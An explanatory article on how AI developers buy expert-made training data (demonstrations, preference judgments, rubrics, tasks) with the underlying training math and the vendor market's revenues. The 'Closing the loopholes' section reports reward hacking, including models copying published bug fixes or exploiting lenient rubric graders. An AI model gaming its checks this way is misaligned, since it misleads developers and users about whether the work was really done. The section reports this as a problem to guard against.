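# Paid Expert Data and the Growth of AI Capability

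## What do AI companies pay experts to make?

Expert data is material that people with professional or academic knowledge of a field are paid to make for training or testing AI models. Physicians, lawyers, programmers, bankers and physicists write answers for a model to imitate, judge the model's answers, list what a good answer must contain, and build practice tasks for the model. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy much of this material from vendors that recruit the specialists and sell their work. The best-known vendors include Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

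### Two stages of training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes these little by little to improve the output by some measure. Training has two main stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pre-training produces a base model, with a broad stock of facts, languages and styles.

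A base model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. When asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model, produced three more requests for stories, two about a child and one about a young man. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of writing exercises, but it is useless as an answer. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, wrote about the frog.

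That further training is called post-training, and it includes everything developers do to a base model to make it useful and capable at tasks. Some of it is imitation, in which the model trains on good answers just as it earlier trained on web pages. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as needing only moderate computing power but being "highly labour-intensive". It adds that synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, has begun to reduce the labor. It also attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs.

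The internet cannot supply the data for this second stage as it did for the first. It holds vast amounts of finished work, but a lawyer's memo rarely appears online with the request that prompted it, the files the lawyer worked from and a judgment of how good it was. Much professional work is confidential and is never published. Existing documents also cannot include rankings of answers that a model has only just produced. Ouyang and colleagues had to pay people to write plain instructions at the very start, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 any.

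### The four products

The simplest thing an expert can sell is a demonstration, a worked answer for the model to imitate. For example, an accountant might be asked how a bakery should write off the cost of a new oven, and write out the full answer. Workers call the polished version a "golden output", according to Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 of them. Some also have to write down every step that led them to the answer, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning.

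A preference judgment is a person's choice of the best of two or more model answers. For example, a cardiologist might read two replies to a patient's question about chest pain and mark the one she would rather the patient received. Choosing a reply takes less work than writing one, but it also provides less information, since the mark doesn't include her reason. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes how a model trained on such choices may learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point, rather than learning the harder skill of checking facts against reliable sources.

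A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit. It is a list of weighted criteria, written for one task, that a person or program uses to score an answer. For example, an emergency physician might list what a reply about an unresponsive neighbor has to include. OpenAI has published a medical benchmark, a standard test for models, that includes such a question. A model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that refining a single rubric can easily take ten hours or more.

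The last product is the task, usually sold with an environment. A task is a prompt with an objective and a way to grade the result. The environment is the simulated software, files and tools that the model works with. For example, a programmer takes a version of a real code base that contained a bug, writes an instruction to fix the bug, and supplies tests that the fixed program must pass. Mechanize, a startup that makes such tasks, compares them to the take-home assessments that employers give job applicants. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, and their list of environments includes imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use.

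Code tests are one kind of verifier, an automatic check of whether an answer is right. Law and consulting have few verifiers, so a rubric tends to determine the grade, and the environment can become very elaborate. Mercor calls one type of project world-building. As Dzieza describes it, a team of bankers, lawyers or consultants receives its own email accounts, calendars and chat apps and acts as a real team working on an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centers. The team produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then looks for requests that a model working in this world will fail, and writes rubrics and golden outputs for them.

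Developers often have no use for a request that their model already handles well, so workers look for requests that it fails on, which they call "stumpers". One worker told Dzieza that finding them "sounds easy, but it's really hard". Presumably it gets harder as models improve. If so, producing the same number of useful tasks will take more expert time each year.

### From crowd workers to specialists

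Almost any sighted adult could do the early work of labeling data for AI. The large image collections used for machine learning in the early 2010s depended on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people labeled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies apiece. Scale AI later built its own platform, Remotasks, where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for developers of self-driving cars.

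Labeling language was harder, even when the job looked simple. In 2022 Surge AI re-examined a Google collection of Reddit posts that workers in India had sorted by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. In one example, recounted in Contrary Research's 2026 profile of Surge, a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food was labeled as love. Surge sells better labels, so it has a commercial interest in the 30% figure, but the example shows that the quality of a label is limited by what the labeler knows.

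In 2022, InstructGPT showed that a relatively small amount of human work could greatly improve a language model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. The contractors supplied example answers for about 13,000 prompts, including variants the team assembled from the same instruction. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine model answers each. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings yielded at least about 200,000 comparisons before the team dropped ties. A second model, trained on these comparisons to predict the contractors' preferences, then scored InstructGPT's answers to 31,000 more prompts, which needed no human answers or rankings.

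The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. People who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the contractors who trained it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training used less than 2% of the computing and data used for pre-training.

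The comparison measured only whether people liked the answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, and the small model lacked the large one's knowledge. The training also lowered scores on several academic tests of reading and translation, until a change in method recovered most of the loss. OpenAI's interpretation was that human feedback "unlocks" abilities the base model already has and can teach it little that is new. An important question about expert data is whether the same holds for the far larger and more specialized purchases of recent years.

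To compare made-to-order material with public data, Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language exercises, using roughly a million examples from each. Judges preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time against one and 79% against the other. The test somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because its prompts came through the same OpenAI service as most of InstructGPT's training prompts, though from customers whose requests had not been used in training. The team explains the result more generally, saying that public collections lean towards questions with answers that a computer can easily check, while more than half of what customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

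The 40 contractors were educated but were not specialists. Of the 19 who answered a survey, none had a doctorate, and about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification. OpenAI chose them for their ability to spot sensitive content and their agreement with its researchers, and generally told them to skip whatever they lacked the expertise to evaluate. The demonstrations they wrote for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a sentence or two.

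That could not last once chatbots gave passable answers to medical and financial questions, because the people checking the answers had to know whether they were right. "A year ago, we could get away with hiring undergraduates," Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, told Reuters in *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024). By then the company was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. Programmers were in demand even earlier. At the start of 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small staffing agency that matched overseas engineers with startups, for 1,200 software engineers at once. The Verge reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, took the request as a sign of where the industry was going, and that Mercor was soon selling to AI developers directly. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts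 in physics, biology and engineering* describes the same shift to experts at Scale AI, Toloka and Turing.

The product also changed. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, two models that work through a problem at length before they answer, showed that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could produce large gains, because in those fields a verifier can score an attempt without human help. Developers wanted the same gains in finance, law and medicine, where no such check exists, so during 2025 they began paying professionals to write scoring criteria, or rubrics, by hand. People in the data industry told The Verge that developers were ordering tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate demand, and no developer has published a count. Still, vendors have reorganized to meet the new demand. Surge had set up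 a division for environments by September 2025, and by August 2026, according to Contrary Research, it was marketing them as its biggest product. Barber and Denain found that routine office work, such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records, is one of the main areas of growth. Customers still buy the older products too. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that they keep adding new kinds of data to the old.

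### If computing outgrows the experts

Computing for AI is growing very fast. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would roughly double in 2026, to about $19 billion, and better chips tend to make the amount of computing grow faster than the spending. Expert time, the hours that specialists spend making, checking and correcting expert data, has no comparable source of growth. Vendors can recruit more of the existing cardiologists and pay them to work more evenings, but a new cardiologist takes well over a decade to train. If computing grows several-fold a year and expert time does not, does the growth of AI capability slow?

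It depends on whether the two inputs are what economists call complements or substitutes. If a taxi company buys more cars but hires no more drivers, it will carry few extra passengers, because most of the new cars will stand idle. Cars and drivers are complements in this case, and the scarcer one sets the limit. If the cars can drive themselves, they become substitutes for drivers, and a shortage of drivers hardly matters. Which relationship holds depends on the technology and can change.

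Barber and Denain argue that human work and computing are complements, at least for reinforcement learning at present, because a developer who adds computing without varied, well-made tasks risks wasting much of it. InstructGPT suggests that human work can substitute for computing, since a modest amount of human work improved the model, by one measure, as much as making it more than a hundred times larger. The worry about a limit depends instead on whether computing can substitute for human work, through better verifiers, synthetic data, or AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgments, rubrics or scores that a person would otherwise write.

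Many AI researchers expect that computing can replace human experts. They often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which rely on computing power tend in the end to beat methods which rely on human knowledge. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told The Verge that if the developers are right about where AI is heading, their need for human data should fall as performance rises. So far their spending on it has risen. This could be because experts' work complements computing, or because it is a cheap convenience that developers buy in bulk until something replaces it.

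## How does an expert's hour become a training signal?

Training changes a model's weights to make some number larger or smaller. A cardiologist's opinion of an answer can affect the weights only once a training program converts it into such a number. The method differs for demonstrations, preference judgments, rubrics and tasks.

### Demonstrations

With a demonstration, the number is the probability that the model gives to the expert's own words. Call the request x and the expert's answer y, a string of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. At each point the model gives a probability p to every token that could come next. Training tries to reduce a quantity that researchers call the loss:

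loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

The vertical bar means "given". If the model gave the expert's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds only 0.1 to the loss. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6, and the training program makes a bigger change to the model. When an accountant explains how to write off a bakery's oven, the model probably learns most from the number of years and very little from words like "the".

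Pre-training uses the same loss on far more text. Demonstrations are so few that a model may train on each one many times. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on each demonstration 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but they continued because people preferred its answers after more passes.

This loss does not distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. Predicting a harmless synonym incurs the same penalty as predicting the wrong tax year if the model gave the accountant's actual word the same probability in both cases. Demonstrations also lack the examples of bad answers that preference judgments include.

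### Preference judgments

To turn a choice between two answers into a number, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

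Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores. The second model in InstructGPT's training, known as a reward model, learned to estimate them. For each human judgment, the loss of such a model is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to the reply the cardiologist preferred and 1.2 to the other. Those scores imply a probability of only 27% for her choice, so training will raise the score of the reply she preferred and lower the other. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labelers it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

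The language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. If nothing held it back, it could drift towards strange answers on which those scores mean nothing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs.

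Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut that needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. They began with a known solution to the problem above. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, p₀(y), multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

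r(y) = β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] + a term that is the same for every answer to that request

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two answers:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

Training on it raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the shortcut did at least as well as the longer route. It is still in use. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained their models on the chosen answers as demonstrations and then applied this loss to the pairs. The shortcut reduces the computing needed but not the cardiologist's time,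 since she makes the same judgments either way.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the hidden score with one that anybody can inspect. In the simplest version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, a model acting as grader decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

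A unit test is then a rubric with a single criterion.

HealthBench, the OpenAI medical benchmark that includes the question about the unresponsive neighbor, is a large public collection of rubrics. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation. The conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for advice that would mislead the user, and a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applies them. An answer's score is its points divided by the total positive points available.

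The table applies this scoring to the neighbor question with a shortened rubric. HealthBench has criteria for CPR, the pulse and the defibrillator, but the other two criteria, all the point values and both answers are invented. Answer A tells the user to call an ambulance, start CPR and send someone for a defibrillator. Answer B explains that the cause may be a heart problem, low blood sugar or a stroke, and tells the user to call an ambulance, check for a pulse and give the neighbor some water.

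| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Perform CPR | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Check for a pulse | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Find a defibrillator | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives an unconscious person water | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, out of 30 | | 25 | 7 |
| Score | | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The average of the two scores is 0.53. Answer A is above it and answer B is below, so training makes everything in answer A more likely and everything in answer B less likely, including B's advice to check for a pulse, which the rubric rewards. The training program has only one score for the whole answer, so it can't credit individual sentences. Training separates the good parts from the bad only over many attempts, as pulse checks appear in other answers without the glass of water.

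OpenAI built HealthBench for testing, but Gunjal and colleagues also used part of it for training. They trained a small open model on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers and 34.8% when trained with the physicians' rubrics. In rubric training, a grader read the criteria and gave each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10, which worked better in their experiments than adding up points. The test favored the rubric-trained model because it scored answers by the same sort of criteria used in that model's training. Still, the result suggests that a physician's list of criteria can be more useful for training a model than a physician's answer.

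They also tried one generic list of criteria for every request, such as whether the answer was concise and correct. It did worse than criteria written for each request. That matters for expert time, because it means that a physician can't write one good rubric for all of cardiology and go home. (Models can draft rubrics too, a possibility that belongs with the other substitutes for experts.)

It is hard to write criteria that a grader can apply consistently. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed 200 HealthBench cases and kept only criteria with a clinically meaningful line between pass and fail. They dropped criteria about style, such as conciseness, as too subjective. After this review, eight cases had no criteria left.

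### Many attempts at one task

Comparing answers with their average, as in the neighbor example, is also how models learn from tasks with a verifier. The usual method is group-relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task many times, 64 in DeepSeek's case and 16 in that of Gunjal and colleagues. A verifier or grader scores every attempt. The training program then works out an advantage for each one:

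advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected score. Using the group average instead saves much of the memory and computing that the second model needed.

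Suppose one attempt in 64 succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.016 and the standard deviation 0.12, so the success has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13. Training then pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the successful attempt. If half the attempts succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

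However, if all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The weights do not change, so the developer has paid for the task and the attempts without improving the model.

### Setting the difficulty

When a model passes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success, and 128 attempts give 92%. At 0.1%, 64 attempts give 6%. Both tasks would look nearly impossible to the person who wrote them, but the first is useful for training far more often.

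Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. They also wanted tasks of varying difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model can start to learn from the 0% tasks after it has trained on the others. Once the model passes a task around 70% of the time, a developer might retire the task and move on to harder ones, so each improvement in the model brings the existing tasks closer to retirement.

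Software can measure pass rates and skip tasks that give no signal. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training program that drew extra questions and discarded those the model answered correctly on every attempt or on none. This gave the largest gain of any change in the paper, raising the score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The share of questions with perfect scores kept rising during training, so the program had to discard more and more of them. Those questions came largely from existing competitions and websites, but filtering is much less attractive when each discarded task took a lawyer a day to produce.

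More computing can make up for some poor calibration. A task with a pass rate of 0.1% needs about 1,300 attempts for the same 73% chance of a success, 20 times as many as the 2% task. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes a method that gives hard questions more attempts instead of discarding them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes giving more weight to the rare successes.

Neither method helps with a task that nobody can do. If a file is missing or the answer key is wrong, the pass rate will be 0% even after a million attempts, just as it could be for a task that is merely very hard. The standard way to tell the difference is a blind solve, in which another expert attempts the task without seeing the intended solution. If that expert succeeds, the task is feasible and the model has something to learn. The check can take as long as the task itself, so it may use a day of expert time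 without adding anything to the training set. Adjusting the difficulty afterwards also takes skill, because somebody has to know, for example, which fact to remove from a case file to make a diagnosis harder but still possible.

### Closing the loopholes

A task of the right difficulty can still train the wrong behavior if a model can earn a high score without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. A model asked to fix a bug might search for a published solution, or look through the project's saved history for a later version in which a programmer has already fixed it. Because the cheat scores well, reinforcement learning makes it more common. One founder said that checking for this takes "many many iterations". Models had become less prone to such tricks over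 the preceding year, but reward hacking remained the top concern.

Refining a grader is slow because each round needs a training run and a reader. The developer lets the model attempt the task, then someone reads the high-scoring attempts, finds those that didn't deserve their scores, and fixes the grader before the next round. An engineer can often spot the cheating in programming tasks, but only a lawyer is likely to notice when a legal memo that got full marks is subtly wrong.

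In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how the problem grows when a model is the grader. They trained a small model on about 12,500 medical requests, each with its own rubric, and used a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader. At intervals, they took the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to give credit and asked three much stronger models whether the answers met them. All three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

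*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault, in which graders still credit a criterion after researchers remove the relevant information from the answer. Correcting such an error can reverse the direction of training. In the neighbor example, a grader might credit answer B for CPR because it mentions the heart, and might overlook the water. Answer B would then tie answer A at 25 points, and the model would learn nothing from the pair. If the grader also mistakenly credited answer B for the defibrillator, training would favor answer B even though it never mentions CPR.

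Better graders fix only part of this. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the better grader against those from the original model. Strong AI models acting as judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. The two physicians reviewing HealthBench had dropped conciseness as too subjective to grade.

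The rubrics were a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% checked for errors or unwanted content, so a longer answer was usually safer. These rubrics came from an automated collection, and experts may well write better ones. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the share that checks for errors or unwanted content is 22.5%. But human authors also face a problem that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or overconfident than to list the facts it should include. A physician may learn which of those flaws matter only after a model has trained on the rubric and exploited the gap, and then has to revise the rubric.

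Most of what the expert contributes is not in the prompt. Anyone can ask for a memo on a merger, but the expert knows what would make it good, can show that the supplied files are enough to write it, and can recognize a bad memo that scores well. Vendors also have to check the experts, some of whom use a language model to do the work they are paid for. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard".

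### How much information does an hour hold?

One way to compare the four products is to count bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figures below are rough estimates based on assumed working speeds, not measurements.

Demonstrations provide by far the most information per hour. Suppose an expert writes 500 words an hour, or roughly 700 tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can gain at most 16 bits of information from one token early in pre-training, and about 3 bits for most of it. At 3 bits per token, an hour of writing holds about 2,000 bits.

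A preference judgment holds at most one bit of information, and less when people disagree. If there is a right answer and labelers make mistakes independently, then labelers who agree 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time, and each judgment carries about a third of a bit. An expert who compares six pairs of long answers in an hour therefore supplies about two bits. Rankings are more efficient, but a ranking of nine answers holds at most about 18 bits even though it contains 36 comparisons, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the result for A and C adds nothing.

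For a task with a pass-or-fail verifier, the amount of information in each attempt depends on the task's difficulty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites an estimate of about one bit per attempt in reinforcement learning. That is the maximum for a pass-or-fail result, reached only at a pass rate of 50%. At 2%, failure is expected, so an attempt carries 0.14 bits on average. A round of 64 attempts then yields 9 bits, and at a pass rate of 0.1% it yields less than one. If the task took an expert ten hours to make, one round yields about one bit per expert hour at 2% and about six at 50%. A ten-criterion rubric that took the same time to make could yield up to 64 bits per expert hour from one round, though the training program loses some of that when it reduces the ten verdicts to one score.

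Developers have spent heavily on rubrics and tasks, though by this count they should buy almost nothing but demonstrations. Bits evidently differ in value. Most of the 2,000 bits in an accountant's answer reflect how that accountant happens to phrase things, while a verdict shows whether the model's own work was right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, calls the success of reinforcement learning a long-standing puzzle for anyone who counts bits this way. According to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, demonstrations still have an advantage where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

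The count also covers only one round of attempts, and a task can be used for many. Each round yields new information and takes more computing, but no more expert time as long as the grader remains reliable. As the pass rate climbs from 2% to 50%, the yield of a round rises from 9 bits to 64. These bits depend on what the model tries as well as on what the expert wrote, but without the expert's grader the attempts would be useless for training. A good task therefore lets a developer use much more computing per expert hour than a demonstration does. Once the model passes the task nearly every time, more computing yields nothing further, and the developer needs a new task.

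## How large is the market, and what does the work cost?

Developers constantly need new tasks, but few people know how much they spend on them. The largest vendors are private companies that don't publish accounts, and their customers guard the details of how they train models. *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and industry insiders gave The Verge a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for 2025, and that about five companies account for the vast majority of the spending.

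### What the vendors take in

Figures for individual vendors come from leaked documents, founders' announcements and investors' research, and some conflict. *Feeding the machine* puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put it above $1.4 billion. For Surge AI in the same year, *Feeding the machine* gives more than $1 billion and Contrary Research gives $1.2 billion, so it isn't certain which company had more revenue. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, reports that Surge's revenue reached $1.4 billion in 2025. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought its run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was closer to $1 billion.

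Mercor's figures are more reliable, because reporters at The Information saw its financial documents in July 2026. Customers paid Mercor $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. Brendan Foody, the chief executive, announced that the run rate had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

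Handshake grew even faster from a smaller start. It ran a job site for students and graduates for a decade before it began selling expert data in early 2025. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its run rate from AI training had risen from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year.

| Vendor | Period | Amount | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | about $870 million | revenue | *Feeding the machine* |
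| Surge AI | 2024 | over $1 billion | revenue | *Feeding the machine* |
| Invisible Technologies | 2024 | $134 million | revenue | Contrary Research |
| Turing | around March 2025 | about $300 million | run rate | Contrary Research |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | revenue | Moreau |
| Mercor | 2025 | about $361 million | revenue, calculated | The Information |
| Handshake | November 2025 | over $150 million | run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
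| Micro1 | December 2025 | over $100 million | run rate | Contrary Research |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | run rate | The Information |
| Handshake | spring 2026 | nearly $1 billion | run rate | The Information |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614 million | revenue | The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | over $2 billion | run rate | Riley |

Run rates make fast-growing companies look bigger than they are. Mercor announced a run rate of $500 million in September 2025, but its revenue for the whole year was about $361 million. Its run rate of $2 billion in June 2026 means that customers paid about $167 million that month, but the monthly average for the first half of the year was $102 million. Revenue over the next year will reach $2 billion only if customers keep ordering at June's pace. Mercor has told investors that it expects its run rate to reach $2.8 billion by the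 end of 2026.

The known revenues for 2025 don't add up to the estimated $10 billion. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion that year. Even if it reached that, Scale, Surge, Mercor and Turing together took in only about $4 billion, and part of Scale's revenue comes from AI applications rather than data. The rest could have gone to the dozens of smaller vendors or to developers' own data teams, or the estimate could be too high. The vendors' combined revenue also counts some money twice, because they buy from each other, as Scale did when it asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers. Contrary Research cites a valuation of $3.8 billion for the whole data-labeling industry in 2024.

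Developers probably spent several billion dollars on expert data in 2025, but it is hard to be more precise. The market has clearly grown since then. By mid-2026, customers were paying Mercor and Handshake alone at a rate of about $3 billion a year.

### How much the vendor keeps

Mercor and Handshake report gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, including the share that goes to the experts. If a developer pays $150 for an hour of a tax lawyer's time and Mercor passes $100 of it on to the lawyer, Mercor reports $150 in revenue. SiliconANGLE (2025) raised this issue when Mercor's run rate passed $450 million. Zeff reports in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* that Mercor defends the method by saying that audit firms recommend it and that Surge and Scale use it too.

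The Information found that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That leaves roughly $200 million of the $614 million for the first half of 2026 for recruiting, project management, checking the work, software and profit. Foody writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so some of the remaining money goes to computing.

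The usual measure of what a vendor keeps is its gross margin, the share of revenue left after it pays the direct costs of the work. Mercor's was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. People in the business also talk about markup, which compares the vendor's share with the expert's pay instead of with the customer's price:

margin = markup / (1 + markup)

Contrary Research reports that Mercor's markup was about 35% in February 2024, which is a margin of about 26%, nearly the same as in 2025. The 2026 margin of 33% requires a markup of about 50%, as in the tax lawyer example. Mercor was therefore keeping a larger share of each dollar than before, even while it competed with several well-funded rivals.

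Mercor's payouts to experts also support this account. According to Contrary Research, the company was paying experts more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025, which comes to more than $375 million over 250 working days. A company with a run rate of $500 million and a margin of 27% would pay its experts $365 million a year, so the figures are consistent if the daily payout refers to working days. Over 365 days, the payouts would exceed what Mercor's customers were paying.

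Gross revenue is the right measure of what developers spend, but it is about one and a half times what experts earn and about three times what the vendor keeps. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. That valuation was about ten times its June run rate for gross revenue, and about thirty times the part Mercor keeps. Some of the $750 million went to employees selling their shares, but Mercor hasn't said how much.

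Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If it only sold experts' hours, a 56% margin would mean charging more than twice what it paid them, and customers would have a strong reason to hire the experts directly. A company can reach such margins more easily by making something once and selling it several times. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI models to practice on.

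### Few customers, who switch quickly

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. A vendor with so few customers can shrink as quickly as it grew. Appen, an Australian company that dominated an earlier period of data labeling, got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million in late 2025.

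Scale AI lost much of its business within weeks of a June 2025 deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers competed with Meta, which could have learned from their data orders which skills they were trying to improve, so OpenAI and Google left. Handshake's chief executive said demand for its services tripled overnight, and Mercor's run rate rose from $100 million in March to more than $450 million by September. TBPN Digest's *bootstrapped surge ai quietly surpassed scale ai with 1b revenue* (2025) describes Surge as another beneficiary, although it charged two to five times Scale's rates.

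Accounts differ on how permanent the loss was. Scale's interim chief executive said in September 2025 that it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Kourabi and Patel wrote four months later that several developers had mostly stopped using it. Either way, the developers quickly found other suppliers. Vendors mostly hire experts as contractors, so a physician who wrote rubrics through Scale could presumably do the same work through Surge.

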